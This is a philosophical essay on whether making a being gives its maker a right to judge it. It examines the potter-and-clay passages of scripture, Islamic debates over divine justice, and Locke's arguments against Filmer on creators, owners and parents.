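# Does Making a Being Give Its Maker the Right to Judge It?

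## What a right to judge includes

Many religious and philosophical traditions hold that makers have a right over what they make. In the religious version, God may call human beings to account because he created them, and in secular versions, parents have a similar right over their children. Defenders mostly argue by comparing the maker to an owner, a benefactor or a parent. Critics reply that the right comes from something other than making, such as power, goodness or having suffered the injury. Some add that the maker of a wrongdoer is in a worse position to complain than anyone else. The dispute spans theology, political philosophy and the ethics of blame, and participants often mean different things by "judge".

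Suppose a maker creates a rational agent that knows right from wrong and acts freely. Out of spite, the agent opens the sluice above a neighbour's field. The water ruins part of the crop and keeps rising. A stranger who knows how the gate works then comes by. The stranger made neither the agent nor the neighbour. What may the maker, the neighbour and the stranger each do to the agent?

### Six acts under one word

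"Judging" the agent could mean any of these:

- assessing the deed: concluding that the agent did wrong and has no excuse
- blaming: holding the wrong against the agent, in anger, in coldness or in open rebuke
- demanding an answer: requiring the agent to give its reasons
- punishing: imposing a hardship on the agent because of what it did
- restraining: stopping the agent from doing more, by force if need be
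- compelling repair: making the agent close the gate, replant or pay

Assessment has the fewest requirements. Anyone with the evidence may do it, including someone who reads about the flood a century later. Even so, as the legal philosopher John Gardner points out, a person can suspend judgement instead.

Blame adds something to assessment, though philosophers disagree about what. The candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) include an emotion such as resentment, a change in one's relationship with the wrongdoer, and a kind of protest. Some philosophers think a judgement about the wrongdoer is enough. A criminal who recognises that his partner's scheme is wicked but admires how skilfully the partner carried it out seems to be a counterexample, because he makes the judgement without blaming anyone.

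A right to judge might also include a right to demand an answer. Angela Smith, in *Deep Responsibility*, ties responsibility to answerability. On her view, a person is responsible for something if it would make sense to ask her for the reasons that justify it. It would make sense for the stranger to ask the agent why it opened the gate, but this doesn't establish that the agent owes the stranger a reply, since people often have no duty to answer a sensible question.

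John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains the classic argument for separating the right to punish from the right to compel repair. Locke, an English philosopher, imagines people living without a government. He thinks a moral law still binds them, and that this law would be useless if nobody had the power to enforce it. Since nobody in that condition outranks anybody else, whatever one person may do to enforce the law, everyone may do. So a stranger may punish a wrongdoer, in proportion to the wrong. But only the victim may claim or waive compensation, though a stranger may help the victim recover it. Locke concludes that a magistrate can waive an offender's punishment but not the compensation he owes the victim.

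On this account, a human maker has only the rights the stranger has. But Locke's conclusion depends on the premise that the parties are equals, and anyone who believes in a maker's right will deny that the maker and the agent are equals. Locke himself puts God above everyone, as their maker and owner. His argument is good evidence that these rights can belong to different people, but it cannot show that makers lack an additional right.

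A person can also lose the right to blame someone while keeping the right to restrain them. The legal theorist Nicola Lacey and the philosopher Hanna Pickard give an example in *Why Standing to Blame May be Lost but Authority to Hold Accountable Retained* (2020). A parent goes out and leaves an older brother in charge, with instructions to send his little sister to her room if she misbehaves. He winds her up until she starts throwing things and overturning the furniture. If he then condemns her character, she can fairly retort that he made her do it, but he may still send her to her room. If he let her wreck the house because he thought he had lost the right to object, the parent would have a second complaint against him. The example seems convincing, but the brother got his authority from the parent. Lacey and Pickard accept that what gives anyone such authority in the first place is a separate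 question, and that is the question about makers.

Even with blame alone, a person can be right to feel it without having the right to express it. Patrick Todd, in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), describes a man who keeps interrupting his partner. A friend may rightly feel indignant about it and still have no business telling him so.

Distinguishing these acts matters because people who argue about makers tend to establish a right to one act and then assume a right to the others. Showing that the maker may restrain the agent, for example, does not show that the maker may also punish it.

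### Being responsible, and answering to someone

The agent did wrong, knew it and could have done otherwise. Why does that not settle the matter?

Being responsible is a relation between an agent and a deed, and the facts about the deed settle whether it holds. Holding someone responsible involves a further party, and those facts may not settle who that is. Todd applies this distinction to God in *Does God have the moral standing to blame?* According to the major theistic religions, God both makes human beings responsible and holds them responsible. Todd argues that the second claim does not follow from the first.

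A person can deserve blame even when a particular critic has no right to give it. G. A. Cohen, whom Todd quotes at length, lists three replies to a critic: "I did not do it", "I had a justification or an excuse", and "Who are you to condemn me?" The first two, if they hold up, answer every critic, while the third answers only one and leaves the rest free to speak. Cohen thinks the third can succeed against hypocrites and against people who helped bring the deed about. In a roughly similar way, a court can lack jurisdiction over a case however strong the case is.

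Such a critic lacks what philosophers call "standing," the entitlement to blame a wrongdoer. A person can lack standing even when the wrongdoer deserves the blame. Some philosophers doubt that people differ in standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets them as thinking that everyone has it, including hypocrites and meddlers. If they are right, making the agent gives the maker no special right to blame it, because the stranger and anyone else who hears about the flood may blame it too.

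Philosophers also disagree about whether to define being responsible or holding responsible first. R. Jay Wallace explains being responsible in terms of the norms for holding people responsible. Smith objects that the conditions for actively blaming someone go beyond those for that person's being responsible, and Maher defends Wallace's approach against her in *On being and holding responsible*. The dispute hardly matters here, because even if "responsible" just means "someone may properly hold this agent to account", that definition leaves open who may do so.

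Stephen Darwall's *Bipolar Obligation* distinguishes two kinds of standing to make a demand of an agent. Anyone may demand that the agent leave the sluice alone, and does so as a representative person with no special stake. The victim can also demand it as the one to whom the agent owed it, and has a discretion that others lack over whether to hold the agent personally to account. A special right for the maker would need to resemble the victim's, so the agent would have to owe the maker something that it does not owe everybody. Flooding the field wrongs the neighbour, but it is unclear why it would wrong the maker.

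### Kinds of making, and what might come with them

Makers differ in how much they contribute. In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke distinguishes the ways a thing can begin, largely by where its parts came from. In creation, no part of the thing existed before. In generation, an outside cause sets off a principle inside the thing, which brings existing particles together by steps too fine to perceive. In what Locke calls making, an outside cause joins or separates visible parts. He gives a man as an example of generation and a picture as an example of making.

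For questions about blame, who settled the thing's nature matters at least as much. Creation therefore means giving a being both its existence and its nature, as theists say God does. Production, which covers Locke's pictures, means rearranging existing material whose nature one did not set. Generation is the old word for begetting or bearing a child. "Maker" covers all three, and the agent at the sluice could have come about in any of these ways. A creator would have decided what sort of mind it had, including whether it could feel spite. A builder would have worked with materials whose behavior was already fixed, and a parent would have started a process that she did not design and could not watch. An argument that works for the creator may fail for the other two, so showing that a claim holds for God often gives little support to the same claim about makers in general.

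Several other things might come along with making, and each could be present without the rest.

Ownership is a right to use a thing, to keep others from it and to dispose of it. If the maker owned the agent, the stranger would need the maker's permission to put it to work in the victim's field. But ownership would not give the agent a duty to obey the maker without some further principle. Hadsell (2024), in *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, makes this objection to the argument that God has authority over people because they are his property.

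Practical authority is the power to give someone a duty by commanding it. Hadsell contrasts it with the position of an expert, whose word is a reason to believe something, and with that of a bully who makes schoolchildren hand over their lunch money. The children have a reason to pay him, but only because they want to avoid a beating. When someone has practical authority, the command itself is at least part of what makes the act right. If the maker orders the agent to shut a gate that the agent ought to shut anyway, we learn little about whether the maker has this authority. But if the maker also orders the agent to spend the next morning chopping wood, and the agent thereby acquires a duty to do it, the maker has practical authority.

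Accountability means being liable to answer to someone for what one has done, and to bear blame, a penalty or a duty of repair. In Darwall's example, given in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of *The Second Person Standpoint*, a sergeant orders a private to do push-ups. A private who ignores the order does more than make a mistake only if the order is valid. In that case, he in some sense wrongs the sergeant and must answer to him.

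Capacity is the ability to stop or repair a harm, including the knowledge needed to do it well. The stranger has this ability but may have no other part of a right to judge. If the stranger opened the same sluice out of spite last month, "who are you to blame me?" would be a fair reply to a lecture from them, but it would be a strange objection to their closing the gate.

### Whose rule did the agent break?

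The maker might complain that the agent disobeyed an order never to touch the sluice, or that it ruined a neighbour's crop. The first complaint is justified only if the maker had the authority to give the order. The second doesn't require that authority, because the agent, like everyone else, already had a moral duty not to ruin the crop.

The *Second Treatise of Government* makes a similar argument about foreigners. Locke says that a country's laws get their force from its legislature, which has no authority over foreigners. To "an Indian", he writes, the lawmakers of England, France or Holland are men without authority. Yet these countries do punish foreigners for crimes, so Locke infers that they must be using a right every human being has to punish breaches of natural law. A critic could answer that visitors accept the local law by entering the country. That would weaken Locke's proof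 that everyone may punish, but it would not undermine his distinction between a legislature's authority and a natural right to punish, because the critic is only offering another way for the legislature to get its authority.

If the agent is charged with breaking the common morality, the fact that the maker made it doesn't change the rule, and at most affects who may enforce it. Making might matter a great deal if the charge is disobedience, but someone would first have to explain how making a being gives a person authority to command it.

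For divine command theorists, the two charges are the same, because they explain moral obligations by God's commands, so breaking the common morality is disobeying God. But as Hadsell notes, the theory works only if God already has legitimate authority, and something still has to explain why he has it.

### The bare fact of making

Suppose we remove what usually accompanies making. The maker gave the agent nothing except existence, never looked after it, has no power over it, and is no wiser or better than the stranger. Does the bare fact of having made the agent give the maker a right, which the stranger lacks, to even one of the six acts?

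Making cannot be isolated perfectly from other possible grounds for a right to judge. Existence may itself be a benefit, in which case nobody can set benefit aside completely. A factor that has no weight alone can also matter a good deal when combined with others. Perhaps making gives some right to a maker who stayed but none to one who walked away, so showing that making alone gives no right would not settle whether it can contribute to one.

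Hadsell goes through power, knowledge, gratitude, our highest good, property and parenthood as explanations of God's authority, and keeps only parenthood. Other writers look to the victim or to whoever can help, or turn the fact of making against the maker. The main answers are:

- Making is enough, and a maker may judge what he made as a potter may judge a pot.
- The maker owns the agent, and owners may judge what belongs to them.
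- The agent owes the maker gratitude for its existence, and obedience is part of the debt.
- The maker brought a needy being into the world, so has duties to it, and must have the authority to carry them out.
- Whoever has the power to enforce a judgement may pass one.
- The wisest and best should judge, whoever did the making.
- Whoever can stop or repair the harm may do so, maker or not.
- The claim belongs to the victim, and others may only help to press it.
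- The maker had a part in what the agent became, and so has less right to blame it than the stranger has.

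## The potter and the clay in scripture and theology

The best-known argument that making a being is enough to give its maker the right to judge it compares God to a potter and people to his clay. Isaiah, Jeremiah and the poet of Job use the comparison, and Paul takes it up in his letter to the Romans. Their purposes differ, and only Paul uses it to answer someone who asks how God can blame people.

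### The prophets' potter

In Isaiah 29:15–16, the prophet is talking to people who plot in the dark and think God can't see them. He tells them they have it backwards, like a dish telling the potter that he didn't make it and wouldn't know how. His point is that whoever shaped a thing knows what is in it, so there is no use hiding from him. He doesn't discuss here what the potter may do with the dish.

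Isaiah 45:9–11 has more to do with rights. The prophet has just announced that God will rescue Israel through Cyrus, a foreign king, and he expects some listeners to dislike the plan. He compares them to a pot that asks the potter what he is making, and to someone who asks a father what he has begotten or a mother what she has borne. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Isaiah 45:9* interprets this as a rebuke to Israelites who will not accept what God has said. They are objecting to how God means to save them, and nobody has accused them of anything until they object. The comparison with parents also has limits. It is absurd for a child to demand that his mother justify having had him, but he may have a good complaint about how she treated him afterwards.

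In Jeremiah 18:1–8, Jeremiah watches a potter at work. A vessel spoils on the wheel, the potter makes the clay into another one, and God asks whether he can't deal with Israel in the same way. God then explains, without mentioning the clay again, that if he announces he will destroy a nation and it gives up its wickedness, he will relent. Jeremiah 18:9–10 adds the reverse case, in which God promises to build a nation up, the nation does evil, and he reconsiders.

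Jeremiah's potter's workshop shows that God is able to remake Israel, but whether he does depends on Israel's conduct, which has no equivalent in clay. Jeremiah also doesn't explain why the vessel spoiled. The cause could be lumps in the clay or grit on the potter's fingers. The potter is free to start again in either case, but it would be odd for him to blame the clay for a flaw he caused.

### Job's clay

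Job is a good man who loses his children, wealth and health, and his friends insist he must have done something to deserve it. In Job 9:12, he grants that nobody can ask God "What are You doing?" He means this as a complaint that God is too strong for anyone to take to court.

In Job 10, Job asks why God took the trouble to shape him like clay and knit him together with bones and sinews, when God now seems to want to turn him back into dust. Job treats having been made by God as a reason for God not to destroy him, whereas Isaiah elsewhere treats it as a reason for the creature to keep quiet. The speakers in Isaiah 64 make an appeal like Job's. They tell God that they are the clay and he is their potter, and in the next verse they beg him not to stay angry.

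As an argument about pots, Job's is no better than the opposite one, because a potter who smashes a good bowl wastes his own work but doesn't wrong the bowl. Job has a case because, unlike a bowl, he can suffer, and he reminds God that God gave him life and showed him kindness. Those facts would matter even if someone else had made him.

God replies in chapters 38–41 with a long description of the world he made. He asks where Job was when the earth's foundations were laid, whether Job has seen the storehouses of the snow, and whether he can catch Leviathan, the sea monster, with a hook. God never names an offence that would explain Job's losses, and the reader knows from the book's opening that there wasn't one. He mostly appeals to making as evidence of what he knows and can do. Job understands too little about the world to say how its maker should run it. In one line God also claims to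 own everything under heaven. Thomas Hobbes later read the speech as resting God's right on power.

After Job backs down, God tells the friends, who had defended God throughout, that Job has spoken rightly of him and they have not. Readers disagree about which of Job's words God is approving, but the verdict is hard to reconcile with a rule that creatures may never argue with their maker.

### Paul and the objector

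In Romans 9, Paul tries to explain why so many of his fellow Jews have not received what God promised Israel. He says God has mercy on whom he chooses and hardens whom he chooses, as he hardened Pharaoh. In verses 19–24, he imagines someone asking why God still finds fault if nobody can resist his will. Paul answers, "who are you, O man, to answer back to God?" He says the thing moulded can't ask its moulder why he made it that way, and that a potter has a right to make one vessel for honourable use and another for dishonourable use out of the same lump.

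The objector's question is a good one. It is about blame, and it appeals to God's own involvement in the conduct he blames. If Paul's reply is to support a maker's right to judge, the argument has to go roughly like this:

1. A potter may do as he likes with a pot.
2. He may do so because he made it.
3. God made human beings.
4. So God may do as he likes with human beings.
5. Judging them is one of the things he may like to do.
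6. So God may judge them.

A potter who owns the clay may squash a bowl he has made, but not because he made it. He does the bowl no wrong because bowls have no interests. Someone who found the bowl and squashed it would do it no wrong either, though the bowl's owner might object. So the example does not support the step from pots to people, who do have interests.

The fifth premise has a different problem. A potter can keep, sell or break a bowl without the bowl having done anything, but he can't blame or punish it, or sensibly ask for its reasons. The commentator in OpenBible's *Romans 9:21*, who otherwise sides with Paul, admits that in strict logic the verse confirms the objection it was meant to refute, because nobody would blame earthenware for having been made badly.

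The argument from the potter faces a dilemma. If people are like clay in the relevant way, God may treat them as a potter treats clay, but they can't be accused of doing wrong. If they are agents who can do wrong, they can be accused, but a potter's rights over clay are little guide to anyone's rights over them.

Joseph Exell raises one of several defences in *The Pulpit Commentary on Romans 9:19-33* when he asks whether the potter is responsible for the composition of the clay. Some lumps are common, and a potter can only work with what he has. This is a fair defence of a potter, who shapes existing material, but a strange defence of God, who on the usual view also made the clay, including whatever is wrong with it.

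A Calvinist commentator in Bible Gateway's *ESV Reformation Study Bible* says that potters may do as they please with clay, but adds that Paul's lump is humanity after Adam's fall, and that everyone in it is actively sinning before God hardens them. On this reading, their sin justifies God's blame, and that part of the argument doesn't rely on God having made them. The objector will also want to know how humanity became sinful if God made it.

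Some interpreters deny that Paul is defending arbitrary choice. They think he has Jeremiah's workshop in mind, where the potter is still working the clay and having trouble shaping it. The Greek verb that most translators render as God having "endured" the vessels of wrath can also mean that he produced them. Paul says that God prepared the vessels of mercy "beforehand", but he omits that prefix for the vessels of wrath. And his objector literally asks who *has* resisted God's will, and the answer would be that Israel has, repeatedly. This is a minority reading, and the standard English translations go against it. If it's right, the dilemma disappears, because Paul's clay stands for people who resist. But then God finds fault with them for resisting him, a reason that someone who hadn't made them could also have.

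### The right to complain

The usual answer to the pot objection is that Paul makes the comparison to tell people their place, not to describe what they are made of or deny that they act. The same commentator in OpenBible says that by this stage Paul has left the objector's question behind and is defending his own reply, that God's dealings are not for human beings to debate. Translators at SIL, which works on Bible translation, explain the Greek behind "talk back" as speaking to God to criticise or argue. On this account, the pot and the person are alike in one respect, that neither may complain against its maker.

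On this reading, Paul is not comparing sinners to pots, but his conclusion is also narrower. When he asks "Who are you to answer back?", he challenges the objector's standing to criticize, as in the last of Cohen's three replies, but does not answer the criticism. The objector had already challenged God's standing to blame, on the ground that God did the hardening. Both challenges could succeed, which would leave God with no right to blame the creature and the creature with no right to object.

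It's also unclear why the creature should lack the right to complain. A pot doesn't complain because it can't speak and has nothing to complain about, but neither is true of Job. A defender could say that the maker is too wise or too good ever to deserve a complaint. The defender may be right, but then the maker is safe from criticism because he is wise or good, and someone equally wise or good who had made nothing would be just as safe.

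### Doing as one likes with one's own

The potter argument doesn't explain why a maker can't wrong what he makes. The Ash'arites, a school of Islamic theology that al-Ash'ari founded in the tenth century, explained it by arguing that everything belongs to God and that nobody does wrong by treating his own property as he pleases.

Al-Ghazali (d. 1111), a member of the school, defines tyranny as disposing of other people's possessions without their permission. He argues that God can't be a tyrant because everything belongs to God. Al-Ghazali accepts that God may therefore torment creatures who have committed no offence, and need not make it up to them later. To show that this is possible, al-Ghazali points to animals, which are slaughtered though they have done nothing to deserve it.

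The conclusion follows if we accept the definition, but a man who tortures his own donkey for fun seems to wrong the donkey even though he takes nothing from anybody. Al-Ghazali, making a different point, tells of a master whom the sultan reprimands for striking his slave. The master defends himself by trying to prove that the slave was disobedient, not by saying that he owns him. Al-Ghazali could reply that human owners hold their property under God's law, whereas God holds his under nobody's. That's a fair distinction, but it means that ownership alone doesn't clear an owner of wrongdoing, and that God's position depends on there being no law over him.

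Al-Ghazali's second argument is that God has no duties to his creatures because nothing can harm him. Al-Ghazali thinks that saying someone must do something means either that he will come to harm if he doesn't or that it cannot fail to happen, as with anything God knows will happen. This argument also depends on the definition. A father who could neglect his child without harm to himself still ought to feed the child.

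Even if both arguments work, they don't give God a right to judge. The right that al-Ghazali defends covers the innocent and the guilty alike, whereas punishment has to be for a wrong. God would have a right to do as he likes with people, the same right he would have over an ant.

### The three brothers

The Mu'tazilites, an older rival school, held that justice binds God as it binds everyone else. In *God's Attributes of Will, Speech, and Justice in Muʿtazilī Thought*, Vishanoff describes justice and God's oneness as their twin principles. They thought we can know by reason alone that it is evil for anyone to harm someone who doesn't deserve it.

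One of their leading theologians, Abd al-Jabbar (936–1025), argued that a sane man knows his duties even if he doesn't know that anyone commanded them. The philosopher John Hare replies that what a word means can differ from what makes it apply, according to Moral Apologetics' summary, *John Hare's God's Command, 6.1.1*. People knew what water was long before they knew about hydrogen. The reply seems sound, so Abd al-Jabbar's argument doesn't prove much. In *Fourth Problem: Divine Justice and Injustice*, the Andalusian philosopher Ibn Rushd makes an argument that is harder to answer. If nothing is just or unjust in itself, then worshipping many gods would have been just had religion ordained it. He adds that in the Qur'an God denies being unjust to his servants. They would learn very little from this denial if, as al-Ghazali thinks, nothing God did could count as injustice.

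The Ash'arites answered with a story. In al-Subki's version, which the University of Washington provides in translation, al-Ash'ari asks his Mu'tazilite teacher al-Jubba'i what becomes of a believer, an unbeliever and a child who have died. Al-Jubba'i says that the believer has a high rank in paradise, the unbeliever perishes and the child is safe. He adds that the child cannot rise to the believer's rank, because the believer earned it by obedience. Al-Ash'ari objects that the child will say this was not his fault, and that he would have obeyed if God had let him live. Al-Jubba'i replies that God will tell the child he would have grown up disobedient and earned punishment, so God did what was best for him and let him die young. Al-Ash'ari says the unbeliever will then ask why God, who knew his future too, didn't do what was best for him.

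Al-Jubba'i has no answer. The conversation may never have taken place (Rosalind Ward Gwynne subtitled her 1985 article on it "The Uses of Fiction"), but the problem remains even if it didn't. In al-Ghazali's version, the three are children who meet different ends, and later writers call them brothers.

*The Matter of the Three Brothers and the Possibility of Divine Justice* explains that Ash'arite writers used the story against two Mu'tazilite doctrines. The first was that God must do what is best for each creature, and the second was that he is just by a standard he didn't choose. The story seriously weakens the first doctrine, because dying early would have been better for the unbeliever and God let him live. The second is harder to refute, since failing to do the best for somebody isn't always an injustice.

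Saemi and Davison (2020), in *Salvific Luck in Islamic Theology*, set out the argument against the second doctrine. It starts from the premises that God is perfectly just and that he saves and condemns people partly because of things they couldn't control, such as when they died. If justice were independent of God's choices, the argument goes, judging people this way would be unjust, so God must decide what justice is. The Mu'tazilites, they explain, denied that it would be unjust. In their view, the unbeliever was unlucky to live so long, but he is in hell for what he did, which the child did not do.

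Abd al-Jabbar supports this with the example of a man who throws ropes to two drowning people, though he knows that only one of them will take hold. The man has been generous to both. In the same way, God gives everyone the chance to earn a reward, even those he knows will refuse it. The Mu'tazilites valued an earned reward more highly than an unearned gift.

The example isn't close enough, because the swimmer who ignores the rope is no worse off than if nobody had thrown it, whereas the unbeliever is much worse off for having had his chance. If he had died young, he would be safe with the child. Saemi and Davison point out that Abd al-Jabbar concedes such a man would have chosen the early death. They suggest on his behalf that the system which offers people the highest happiness may have bad effects God can't avoid. But God had already let one child die young without ruining the system,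 so it isn't obvious why he couldn't have done the same for the unbeliever.

Saemi and Davison also compare the losers to people who buy lottery tickets, who took a gamble and can't complain that someone else won. They answer the objection that God picks the winners by saying that he may have good reasons for leaving a partly random world alone. That reply doesn't fit al-Jubba'i's view, in which God ended the child's life on purpose. It also doesn't address the fact that the unbeliever never chose to buy a ticket.

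The unbeliever has a real grievance, but it isn't clear what the Ash'arites gain from it. Someone who finds it convincing could conclude instead that a just God doesn't send him to hell for ever. If God owes his creatures nothing, the grievance fails, but that doesn't show that the unbeliever is guilty. Al-Ghazali likes to quote a verse of the Qur'an about God and human beings: "He shall not be asked for his doing, but they shall be asked." Even if he is right about what ownership entitles God to do, it explains only the first half of the verse. He needs a separate theory for the second half, on which God creates human actions but human beings "acquire" them, and so are more than puppets. He says everyone can feel the difference between choosing to move and twitching. But he also says that God creates the choice along with the thing chosen, so Paul's objector could still ask why God finds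 fault with people.

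## Locke on makers, owners and parents

Al-Ghazali took it for granted that the world belongs to God. John Locke argued that God owns people because he made them. But Locke was writing against a royalist who gave fathers a similar right over their children and claimed that this right had passed to kings. Locke therefore had to explain why God gains a right over people by making them, while parents gain no such right by having children.

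### Rights by begetting

The dispute began when the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius remarked in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625) that begetting a child gives its parents rights over it. Franklin-Hall (2012), in *Creation and Authority*, points out that this fits badly with the rest of Grotius's theory. Elsewhere, Grotius generally lets one person acquire rights over another only if the other has consented or has done something wrong or negligent, and a newborn has done none of these things.

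Grotius also makes little use of the claim. He thinks small children must obey because they can't reason yet. Older children who can reason but still live at home must obey only in matters that affect the household. Once they leave, they owe their parents honour and gratitude but not obedience. So the duty to obey shrinks as the child becomes less dependent, and Grotius doesn't use begetting to explain it. Franklin-Hall suggests that he may have meant begetting to explain only why the authority belongs to these two adults rather than to others. On that reading, begetting gives parents no special right to judge a grown child.

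Later writers took Grotius's remark to mean more. Thomas Hobbes complained that people appealed to generation as if it were self-evident that "what I have generated is mine". The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf supplied a reason on Grotius's behalf, writing that parents somewhat resemble the Creator because they bring a new person into existence. Franklin-Hall finds little sign that Grotius had this in mind. But if the resemblance is close enough, parents share in whatever right God has as a maker.

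Sir Robert Filmer, an English royalist, defended the right without the limits Grotius had put on it. In *Patriarcha*, which appeared in 1680, long after his death, he argued that a father's power over his children is natural and was originally absolute and lifelong. He held that Adam had this power over all his descendants and that kings hold it now. On this view, everyone after Adam is born a subject, and people can't set up a government by agreement because they were never free to agree. Filmer cited Grotius in support but said he was wrong to think a father's power ends. Filmer believed that fathers no longer have the power of life and death because kings have taken it over. He thought that even God rules as the father of all creation.

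### Locke's reply

In the first of his *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke complains that Filmer never explains why begetting a child should give anyone the power to kill it. He adds that if Filmer is right and everybody is born a slave, then Locke's opinion is worth as much as Filmer's, because slaves are equals.

Filmer gives no reason why fathers have power over their children's lives, so Locke borrows one from other people, that fathers gave their children life. In section 52, Locke replies that someone who gives a thing doesn't always have a right to take it back. This seems right, since a woman who gives a stranger a kidney can't reclaim it if they quarrel. Franklin-Hall takes the idea behind the argument to be that a person who would have had no life without his father can't object to how much of it his father allows him. He thinks this might have some force if the limit were a congenital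 disease, bound up with the person's existing at all. It has much less force when the father kills him.

Locke then denies that fathers give life to their children. He argues that anatomists who have dissected bodies all their lives admit they don't know what many of the parts do, so a ploughman can hardly claim to have designed a body. In section 53, he says that giving life to something means forming its parts, fitting them to their uses and putting a living soul into them. He challenges any father who thinks he has done this to say when his child began to think, and to mend the child when it is out of order.

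In section 54, Locke adds that nobody could make something as complicated as a child without meaning to, and that few fathers are thinking about children when they conceive them. He says God gave people strong sexual desires so that the human race would continue whether or not they intended it. In his view, even couples who want a child contribute little more to making it than Deucalion, who in the Greek myth created people by throwing stones over his shoulder.

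Even if all of that is wrong, and parents do gain absolute power over their children by making them, Locke argues in section 55 that the mother would have at least an equal share of that power, since the child grows inside her and is formed from her body. This is a problem for Filmer, whose case for monarchy requires the father to rule alone.

Locke concedes that someone who really could form a living creature and give it a soul might have some claim to "destroy his own workmanship". He applies this to God in section 6 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, where he argues that people are the work and property of an all-powerful and infinitely wise maker, so they are meant to last as long as God chooses. This is one of Locke's reasons why people may not kill themselves or each other.

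Put together, the argument is roughly this:

1. Whoever designs a living being, forms its parts and gives it life owns it, and may decide how long it lasts.
2. God did this when he made human beings.
3. So God owns human beings.
4. Parents don't design their children or understand how their children's bodies work.
5. So parents don't own their children, or at least not because they made them.

The critic Norman O. Brown, whom Janara quotes, thought Locke had only moved the absolute father, writing that the phantom of fatherhood is "banished from the earth, and elevated to the skies". Whether that complaint is fair depends on the first premise, which Locke barely argues for. In his early *Essays on the Law of Nature*, he treats it as obvious that things are subject to whatever first made them, and asks who will deny that a potter may smash his own pot. Moving from pots to people is a problem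 for Locke, as it is for Paul, because pots have no interests.

Locke's point about gifts makes the premise harder to defend. If giving a child life doesn't entitle a father to take it back, it is unclear why giving life entitles God to do so. Locke says only that a giver does not "always" have such a right, so he can make God an exception, but he needs to give a reason for it.

### The farmer's trees

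Locke's own theory of property seems to favour Filmer. He thinks people own themselves and their labour, and come to own something nobody else has a claim to by working on it. A man who clears and plants such a field owns the field and the crop. Parents also make a child by their own efforts, out of materials nobody else has a claim to.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that if people own what they make, parents would seem to own their children. He reads Locke as avoiding this conclusion by adding a condition, that people own what they make only if they understand the whole process of making it. Parents don't understand how a child forms, so they don't own the child. But a farmer who plants and waters a seed doesn't understand how a tree forms either, so the same condition would mean that he doesn't own his trees and that people own almost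 nothing.

Nozick thinks Locke can't use the other explanations of why parents don't own their children. Locke can't say that human beings can't be owned, because he says God owns them. Nor can he say that God's ownership rules out anyone else's, because God also owns the trees, and people can still own those.

If Locke dropped the condition about understanding and relied on what he says about design, he could distinguish the farmer, who means to grow trees, from most fathers, who, according to section 54, aren't thinking of children. But a child's status would then depend on whether its parents had planned it. A daughter they had hoped for would be their property, while her unplanned brother would be free. Locke would say that even parents who planned a child did very little, but a man who scatters seed on a field also does very little.

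Lawrence Becker, whom Franklin-Hall quotes, made a similar objection in 1976. He doubted that anyone would find a difference in the work involved that would let a Lockean say people own the vegetables they grow but not the children they bear and raise.

### Mothers as owners

Susan Moller Okin used the argument against Nozick, who defended a theory of property much like Locke's. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she points out that people not only produce things but are also produced by other people. A woman is given sperm or buys it, and makes a baby with her own body and the food she eats. Okin notes that this is an unusually clear case of production, since it uses a minute amount of material that is plentiful and otherwise useless. If labour gives ownership, mothers own their children, so everybody starts out belonging to somebody else. This contradicts the premise of Nozick's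 theory that people own themselves.

Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, replies that this is repugnant but not contradictory. Nozick could say that only beings able to plan their own lives own themselves, and that mothers own their children until the children can plan theirs. She then strengthens Okin's argument. Fathers produce children too, so they would be part owners, and the ownership might never end. If an employer can own what an employee makes, parents who own a child could own what the grown child makes.

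Hicks (2015) argues in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism* that libertarians can avoid Okin's conclusion only by requiring an involuntary transfer of property. For instance, freeing a child at eighteen would mean taking her from her owner without the owner's consent, and many libertarians regard forced transfers as the worst thing a government does.

A. John Simmons has a simpler answer, which Andersson quotes. Labour can't create property in a being born to govern itself. A passer-by who works hard to save an accident victim doesn't come to own him, and a slaver gets no title to the people he works to catch. It is hard to see why it should matter that the accident victim had rights before the rescue, whereas the child didn't exist before its parents made it. If a statue came to life and asked to leave, its sculptor couldn't refuse on the ground that he had owned the marble.

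Simmons's answer also explains why farmers may keep their trees. Their right depends on the kind of thing they have made, regardless of how well they understand it. Nozick mentions this possibility without defending it, and says Locke can't use it because Locke's God owns people.

### Creators and producers

Franklin-Hall argues that Locke can use something close to it. He thinks the critics have mistaken the purpose of sections 52 and 53. On his reading, Locke was trying to show there that parents don't have the authority of a creator, as Filmer's defenders claimed. Locke wasn't trying to show that parents don't own their children.

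Locke took his idea of creation from a tradition that goes back to Thomas Aquinas, in which a creator gives a thing its nature and so settles its purpose. Human beings can work out many of the creator's purposes, and from them how they ought to behave, by studying the natures he gave things. So a creator decides the moral rules. A producer only rearranges existing material, and has whatever rights those rules give him.

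On this reading, the farmer is no more a creator than the parent is. He didn't decide what an apple tree would be, so he doesn't have a creator's authority over it. He owns it because the rules let people use trees. The First Treatise supports Franklin-Hall here, since Locke says in it that, in respect of God, a person's property in animals is only "that liberty to use them, which God has permitted". He thinks people's property in animals grew when God let Noah eat them, which Adam had not been allowed to do.

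The rules don't let people use each other, and Franklin-Hall reconstructs how Locke thought reason could discover this:

- God gave people a strong desire to stay alive, so he must want them to.
- They can't stay alive without food and clothing, so he must mean them to use some of what he made.
- A wise creator makes nothing in vain, so they may destroy a thing only for the sake of something nobler.
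- Beings that can think in general terms are nobler than those that can't, so people may use plants and animals.
- Human beings are alike in being able to grasp God's law, so none of them exists for another's use.

Locke's rule about labour comes in only after all this. It settles how equals should divide goods such as apples, and has no bearing on whether one of them can belong to another. Infants can't yet understand God's law, but Locke thinks God showed that he intends them to understand it by giving them the potential to do so. Similarly, seedlings in a tidy garden are evidence that the gardener wants full-grown plants.

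I think this resolves Nozick's dilemma. The farmer owns his trees, but the parents don't own their children, because children, unlike trees, are their makers' equals. It also allows Locke to give replies that Nozick had ruled out. Locke can say that nobody can own an equal, which is consistent with God's ownership because God has no equals. He can also say that God owns everything and licenses people to use some of it.

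If equality rules out owning people, it rules out owning children, however much anatomy their parents know. Franklin-Hall more or less concedes this in a note on whether someone who engineered a rational being would have a creator's rights. Locke's ploughman and the long passage about eyes and organs refute a bad argument for fatherly power, but the case against owning children doesn't depend on them.

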